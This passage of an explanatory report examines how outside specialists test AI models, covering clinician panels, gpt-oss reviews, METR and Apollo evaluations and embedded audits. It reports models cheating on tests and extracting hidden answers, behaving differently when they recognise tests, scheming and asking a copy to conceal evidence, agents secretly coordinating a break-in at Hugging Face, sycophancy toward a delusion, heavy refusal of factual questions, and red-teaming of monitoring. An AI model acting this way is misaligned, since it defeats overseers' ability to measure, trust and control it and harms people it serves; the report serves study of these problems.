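There are good reasons to ask clinicians instead of patients. It would be reckless to have a suicidal teenager test a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Clinicians have also seen many patients, while a patient mostly knows their own case. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots talk to adolescents about mental health, shows how carefully researchers can choose clinicians. Over 100 people answered an open advertisement. The researchers interviewed 19 and chose seven after a paid trial in which candidates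 wrote scenarios and reviewed one another's work. Five more clinicians joined through earlier projects. Together, the twelve had worked in schools, hospitals, community services and private practice.

Users may also find it hard to judge whether an answer is safe. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists rated answers by therapists and language models, and participants had difficulty telling them apart. The GPT-4o update showed that an answer can sound caring and still be bad advice.

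However, clinicians often disagree. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 48% of the time on how well the chatbot had detected risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had responded appropriately. A company that consults only one clinician could therefore get a very different answer than it would from another. When the researchers tried using a model in place of the clinicians, it rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never rated an answer as actively damaging, while the clinicians did so 7% of the time. This was an early version, but it shows that a company could miss harmful answers if it consults clinicians instead of users and then replaces the clinicians with a model.

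Clinicians also see only the people who manage to get care. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental-health disorders who use chatbots, notes that staff shortages, long waits and high costs keep many people from professional help. Clinicians may therefore know little about some of the people who depend most on chatbots.

Users also know which questions they ask chatbots. In the study behind *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a woman with experience of depression recalled asking ChatGPT how many people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide. It answered that about 80% do. She suspected the figure was for attempts, not deaths. A psychiatrist testing the chatbot would also have spotted the mistake, but only if the test had included that question.

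This suggests dividing the work between clinicians, who can judge whether an answer is safe, and users, who can say which questions people ask, at what hour and after how many weeks of talking to the same chatbot. The number of weeks matters because danger can build up slowly, and OpenAI has separately worked on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. Adults who have recovered from a crisis could review the test conversations before the clinicians grade the answers, and point out any that nobody in crisis would type.

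## What do outside specialists add when they test a model?

The clinicians helped OpenAI define a bad answer, but OpenAI's own staff ran the tests. For severe risks, companies also let outside specialists test the models or check how the staff tested them. These specialists mostly look at biological weapons, cyberattacks and scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

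### What OpenAI asks outsiders to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests the model with its own methods and draws its own conclusions. OpenAI arranged several for GPT-5, on subjects such as cyberattacks, laboratory work and deception. It supplied early checkpoints, and some teams got versions with fewer safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Without that text, testers may not be able to tell a model that fails a test on purpose from one that can't do the task.

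Apollo Research, which specialises in the study of scheming by AI models, was one of the outside testers of GPT-5. *A Science of Scheming* reports that, in Apollo's 26 evaluations, the model behaved deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests.

In a methodology review, outsiders read the company's account of how it tested a model and recommend improvements. This kind of review suits experiments that few outsiders could afford to repeat. Reviewers can spot a weak test or a missing experiment, but they depend on the material the company shows them.

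Subject experts try the model on problems from their own work. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version that doesn't refuse requests and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. The specialists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Experts can notice that a fluent answer is too vague to use in a laboratory, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't show. But they have to imagine being a novice, which people with long experience often do badly. A trial with real novices would measure the help directly.

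To test the welfare office's chatbot, a university team could write its own test files, and a welfare lawyer could paste in her ten hardest cases. Either might discover a harm that the company hadn't listed. A statistician reviewing the company's method probably wouldn't find a new harm, but could point out that 15 omissions in 500 files are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 5%. The company's test can therefore barely distinguish the chatbot from the tired caseworker who misses five in 100.

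Governments also bring specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside testing is particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. Some government testers also have rare combinations of skills. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security weaknesses that OpenAI's own checks had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought that an attacker couldn't use either weakness. After combining their knowledge of ordinary computer security and of AI agents, they showed that a sophisticated attacker could. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a successful partnership, so it is weak evidence of how often outside testers find something.

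### How much did reviewers change?

Companies seldom publish what outside reviewers asked for, so the reviewers' influence is hard to measure. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an exception. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it, and OpenAI can't withdraw it if something goes wrong.

OpenAI therefore wanted to know how dangerous the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of someone malicious. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained it to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. They compared the result with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one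 of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the data and methods, and could question the researchers for an hour. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

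Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. It also updated an old virology test and built a new test from 52 protocols that were not available online, so that a model couldn't have memorised them. Other changes, such as explaining how the company had calculated the experts' scores, only made the paper clearer.

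OpenAI explained publicly why it had declined three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and pick the best, in all the tests | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols, to set the threshold | The test is imperfect but measures something the others miss, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
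| Measure how much an open model could help where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in these tests, so the comparison would reveal little |

METR (2025) explains that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already exceeded the experts' baseline. The dispute over it mattered because OpenAI was comparing the new model with o3, and dropping the test would have removed the main evidence that o3 was still below the threshold. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to keep ProtocolQA. The new test also made the assessment less dependent on that one, because o3 fell short of the experts on both.

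OpenAI gave no public reasons for declining the eight less urgent items, although METR reports that the company explained its decisions to METR. METR made 17 of the recommendations and reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

A more important disagreement is about the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR had asked for clear criteria. OpenAI lists clarifying them among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers the request only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. METR's reviewers could therefore help improve the measurements without learning what result would have counted as too dangerous. OpenAI also asked METR to delete a comparison between the draft and the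 published paper from its discussion of this point, because the company considers drafts confidential.

OpenAI adopted half the recommendations, but it had limited what reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or add new ones, and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The record is good evidence that reviewers improved the tests, but not that they affected the release, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below the threshold.

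### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR published an independent evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a technical guide, along with updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This was difficult because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

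The result therefore depends on what an evaluator does with the cheating. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the evaluator discards the five dishonest attempts, the rate is 60%, but it now rests on only five attempts. METR's real data produced a similar spread:

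| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the dishonest attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

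None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly. But finding the answer to a test is different from writing the software, so counting cheating as success may overstate that ability. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

METR didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. But METR based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. METR's judgment on the question that matters most for the threshold was therefore less independent than its tests.

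METR's post adds three things to a developer's system card. First, it reports that the same results support estimates of both 11 hours and more than 270 hours, which readers couldn't have learned from a single published score. Second, it gives an opinion on whether the model crossed a threshold, from an outside organisation that doesn't sell models. Third, it interprets the model's bad behaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that it would catch worse ones too. That inference is reasonable but limited, because nobody can tell from the incidents OpenAI caught how many it missed. METR itself warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have become better at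 hiding them. It adds that nobody can settle this with an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it calls the evaluation "an excellent step forward".

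### Testing a competitor's models

Rival developers also provide outside expertise, and they have large collections of tests that nobody else has seen. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of these tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safety filters relaxed. They published the results in August.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had a version of Claude hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the most worrying conversations, a model questioned a simulated user's delusion and suggested getting help, but began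 to encourage the delusion a few turns later, which a test that stopped after one answer would have missed.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy. The refusals avoided many false statements but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Which models rank higher therefore depends on whether a company counts only false answers or only refusals.

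The exercise also showed that each company's tests closely follow the history of its own models. Anthropic had designed one set of scenarios around problems it already knew about in Claude. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude's strong results may partly reflect that the attacks were developed against other models. Developers tend to write tests for faults they have seen, but a new model may have different ones. Bowman and colleagues conclude that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for tests.

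OpenAI gave some support to this. Most of Anthropic's findings matched problems that OpenAI was already working on, but Anthropic had also tested for things OpenAI didn't prioritise, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders or drift into spiritual language in long conversations. OpenAI found these tests useful for checking its models in unusual situations. Neither company published how many faults it learned about only from the other, so we can't tell how much each had been missing.

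A rival brings new ideas, but it may be unfamiliar with the model and mistake its own technical problems for a weakness in the model. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the software didn't use OpenAI's standard method for letting a model operate tools. That is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all the conversations. Anthropic also left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the software didn't work well with it. Both companies avoided precise comparisons because of the risk of such mistakes.

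Two large developers are also likely to overlook some of the same everyday harms, such as the exemption missing from a claimant's summary. Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising. They suggest that developers publish their tests instead, so that anyone can use them. This would spread the ideas with less effort, but a developer could then train a model to pass the tests.

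### Too little time

Outside testers often get a few days to assess a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five working days for GPT-6 Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio follows, states that independent evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

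Longer tests are better because they give evaluators time to read what the model did, notice that a test has gone wrong and run it again. If METR had simply run its software and reported the result, it might have published a time horizon of more than 270 hours. Four days to test for a possible biological danger seems hard to defend, even though a company earns nothing from a finished model until it is released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing power are both putting pressure on evaluators.

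Choosing which checkpoint to test is also difficult. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied before. Early testing gives the developer time to correct the model, but the results may not apply to the version customers get. Apollo tested GPT-5.4 on a near-final checkpoint, which was closer to the product but left less time for changes. For GPT-5.5, it compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier ones, which helps with both problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, or when a company gives a released model new tools.

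### Test conditions and real use

Evaluators also have to guess how people will use a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and that better ones might have drawn out more ability. Evaluation is harder when several models work together. Anka Reuel, who led the study of social impact reporting, told NPR that each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to a group of agents, adds sources of variation to the results. A group of OpenAI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so testing one agent at a time might not have revealed the danger.

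A test is also less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 2%. If it recognised more tests, the measured rate would fall further without the model being safer.

OpenAI and Apollo worked on a training method meant to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For o4-mini the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. OpenAI warns that the models had also become better at recognising tests, so the training may explain only part of the drop.

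Experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its harmful covert actions, while inducing awareness reduced them. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Those are different models, so the figures don't establish a steady trend, but in May 2026 Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined.

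OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that evaluators have fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. The two views are compatible, since the evidence could be good for today's models but worse for later ones. Reading a model's chain of thought helps for now, because models often mention in it that they suspect a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

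### Testing that comes after the danger

Even a perfect test just before release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual practice of testing before release with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those products mainly endanger customers, so they can be tested shortly before they are sold. But an AI developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it.

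The incidents of 2026 made this argument more persuasive. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so outsiders brought in shortly before release would have arrived after the break-in. The tests themselves can also be risky. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations run by two outside partners, in incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack.

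Apollo Research wants independent specialists to examine training runs for scheming as it develops. Apollo accepts that developers know their own training far better than any outsider. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, and that one outside team could develop those skills by working with several companies. Such a team could also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion. The plan depends on many companies taking part, because a team that sees only one developer's training can't compare it with that of others.

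Late tests can still be useful. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, METR reported that an OpenAI model was exploiting faults in its tests and looking for hidden answers. Nobody could have predicted a break-in at another company from that, but it was a reason to watch such models more closely during testing. Outsiders might have learned more if they could also have followed OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI came closer to this in November, when it allowed Apollo, METR and two other organisations to examine its models during training and internal use, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports.

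## What do outsiders find when they review a company's risk assessment from inside?

An outsider who tests a finished model can't see how the company trained it, how staff use it or why they judged it safe. Since 2025, a few developers have let outsiders examine some of this. METR carried out nearly all of the published reviews, so the evidence depends heavily on one organisation's judgment. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. Its main reviews dealt with quite different questions.

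| Subject | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Did Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose as little risk of sabotage as Anthropic claimed? | About ten weeks |
| Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report | Did Claude Opus 4.6? | Three weeks |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Could Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic's monitoring | How well does it stand up to attack? | Three weeks |
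| Four developers | Could agents inside the companies escape human control? | A four-week assessment window |
| OpenAI's agents | What did they do during the Hugging Face break-in? | Six days on site |
| Anthropic's pace of development | How much faster are its models improving, and why? | Eleven weeks |

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4, because the model was unreliable at long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

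A small METR team received the full report, samples from Anthropic's tests and a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down while still having them, and its chain of thought becomes a poor warning of them. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing alone would probably not have revealed this, because testers can't tell from a chain of thought how training shaped it.

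METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a limited check on a whole company. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the new model.

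METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change the main conclusion. The counts don't include every change, because Anthropic also dealt with points that METR had raised only in conversation. One remaining dispute was whether the model could recognise tests. METR thought Opus 4 might do so without writing anything about it, in which case Anthropic had trusted its own results too much.

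Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and again agreed with its conclusion, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections. First, Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios but hadn't studied in depth how often the model recognised them. METR had its own reason for doubt, because it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't searched for cheating in exactly the same way. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

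Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done less well than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report had faults nobody had caught.

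After Anthropic revised its report in early March, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, though such goals could also arise at other stages. METR still acknowledged that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a company doesn't have before it releases a model.

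### The survey of 16 employees

METR examined the survey more closely that spring, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's usual tests couldn't settle the question because the model did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. Staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

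Five of the 16 participants first gave answers implying that the model might meet the threshold. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. In May, METR (2026) reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR discovered this only in a second round of review, so a reviewer with good access can still repeat a company's mistake.

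METR explains in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees thought the model had a 40% chance of reaching the threshold, they would all choose that option, and the company could report that nobody expected the model to reach it. Yet a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write down any percentage.

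Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher risk level applied. The company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

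METR also thought it wasn't enough for Anthropic to consider and rule out only the full automation of research. Research could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR advised Anthropic to watch for earlier signs of such a speed-up, such as changes in the efficiency of its training methods and in its spending on research.

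METR did not review the same risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has assessed a recent Anthropic risk report using non-public data and answers to its follow-up questions, but such a review doesn't apply to later models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, although its own conclusion depended largely on the judgment of a few experts.

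### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring

In those reviews, METR checked arguments mostly by reading documents and written answers. In March 2026, it tested one of the safeguards the arguments relied on, Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company. Anthropic had cited this monitoring as a reason to think Opus 4.6 would have trouble carrying out ambitious sabotage.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the developer's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Testing a model through an API could not have found them, because they were in the company's systems rather than in the model.

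It is unclear how serious the remaining weaknesses are. One outsider examined a subset of the systems for three weeks, and a longer search might have found many more weaknesses or very few. But the result is a problem for any risk report that counts monitoring as a safeguard, because the outsider found faults that Anthropic's own staff had missed.

### Four companies at once

The risk from a model depends partly on how a company uses it. An agent can do less harm with few permissions and close supervision than with wide access and little supervision. It therefore makes sense to assess a company as a whole, a goal METR (2025) had set the previous November.

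In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI within the company. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

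Two months earlier, in March, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. Both judgments can be right, because a few agents could run unnoticed for a while without causing a catastrophe. But readers would probably be reassured by the March review alone and alarmed by the May report alone, so the choice of question matters a great deal. Anthropic chose the question for the March review, because it wrote the report that METR was checking.

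"Plausibly" is also vague, and the finding applies only to agents as they were in February and March. Later events made it look less cautious. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Readers of the May report could at least examine most of METR's reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it pointed out.

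### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August to find out how the agents had behaved. METR's *Featured Research* page lists the resulting report, dated 26 August, as a "brief independent investigation".

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring software in OpenAI's test worked, rather than stealing the answers. Outsiders could hardly have learned this by testing the model, because the evidence was in the agents' records, which OpenAI held.

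The investigators had less access than the word "embedded" suggests. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There were also 70,000 messages, which would take one person about 73 working days to read at half a minute each. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The broad account is probably sound, since hundreds of agents left similar traces, but the investigators could easily have missed a rare and important message.

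The investigation also began only after the harm had occurred. The pilots that OpenAI announced in November could show whether outsiders can catch such behaviour earlier, but it is too soon to judge them.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most detailed review so far examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, a question that Anthropic's staff survey had handled badly. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix each model's faults. METR worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November.

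Anthropic supplied much of the evidence that METR had asked for in the spring. According to thezvi, a blog that quotes METR's report at length, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, figures for computing power and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from them and withheld a small amount of other information.

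For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it includes doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as whether the index measures the right thing. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks with easily checked results. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a promising research question, could be slower. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually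 slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of it, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the index figure, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and was not yet making the most important contributions on its own, although they saw signs that this could change soon.

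The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and individual speed is not the same as the company's overall speed.

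Even if the staff were right, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with six months of staff work and six months of waiting for models to train. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their part shrinks to about two weeks, but the project still takes six and a half months.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no significant ones, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply finding what it had expected.

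### Do Anthropic's own figures agree?

Anthropic had published estimates of its own in system cards, and each sounds like a measure of the same speed-up.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A minimum for the speed-up |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | The speed-up, without the newest unreleased models |
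| 1.9 times | METR | Growth in test scores, including those models |
| About 2 times | METR | Its judgment from all the evidence |
| About 12 times | Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity |

The Haiku figure and METR's 1.9 are closely related. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The figure in the Opus 5.5 card is harder to compare because it is a minimum, which is a weaker claim than a best estimate. It doesn't contradict METR's result, and it happens to match the lower end of METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work describes who does the work, and it can't be converted into a speed without knowing how long the work would have taken otherwise.

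Anthropic finished training three more models, still unreleased, between July and October, and their scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With public models alone, thezvi points out, one could still make that argument. An outside tester could not have included the unreleased models. METR had also tested Opus 5.5 itself and published the results on the day of its release, but a test of one model can't show how quickly its successors are improving.

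METR also used its inside access to compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a fuller private version and other confidential data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is perhaps the strongest argument for letting outsiders in, because someone who had read only the public report could not have known that it understated the acceleration.

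The difference may also affect Anthropic's obligations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but says her colleagues did the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

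### The evidence that readers can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment more than it would like.

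McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, since any competitor could use a description of what speeds up research. But it applies to almost everything an outsider might learn about the subject, so a company could use it to justify redacting nearly any such study.

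Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. It isn't clear which way this would influence its redactions, because rapid progress might both attract investors and alarm regulators. Readers can't tell from the published version, and METR can't show them what was redacted.

Earlier reviews required less trust. Anthropic had removed only five passages from its public sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and METR judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. By November the question had shifted from whether a model was dangerous to how the company builds its models. The best evidence on that is also the most valuable to competitors. A second organisation could reduce the problem by reading the full report and publishing only whether it agrees. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and supports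 a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the information.

METR couldn't check some information, such as Anthropic's estimates of computing power and OpenAI's infrastructure data. An evaluator with inside access may therefore still depend on the company's account on the points where a mistake would matter most.

### Can a handful of people assess a whole company?
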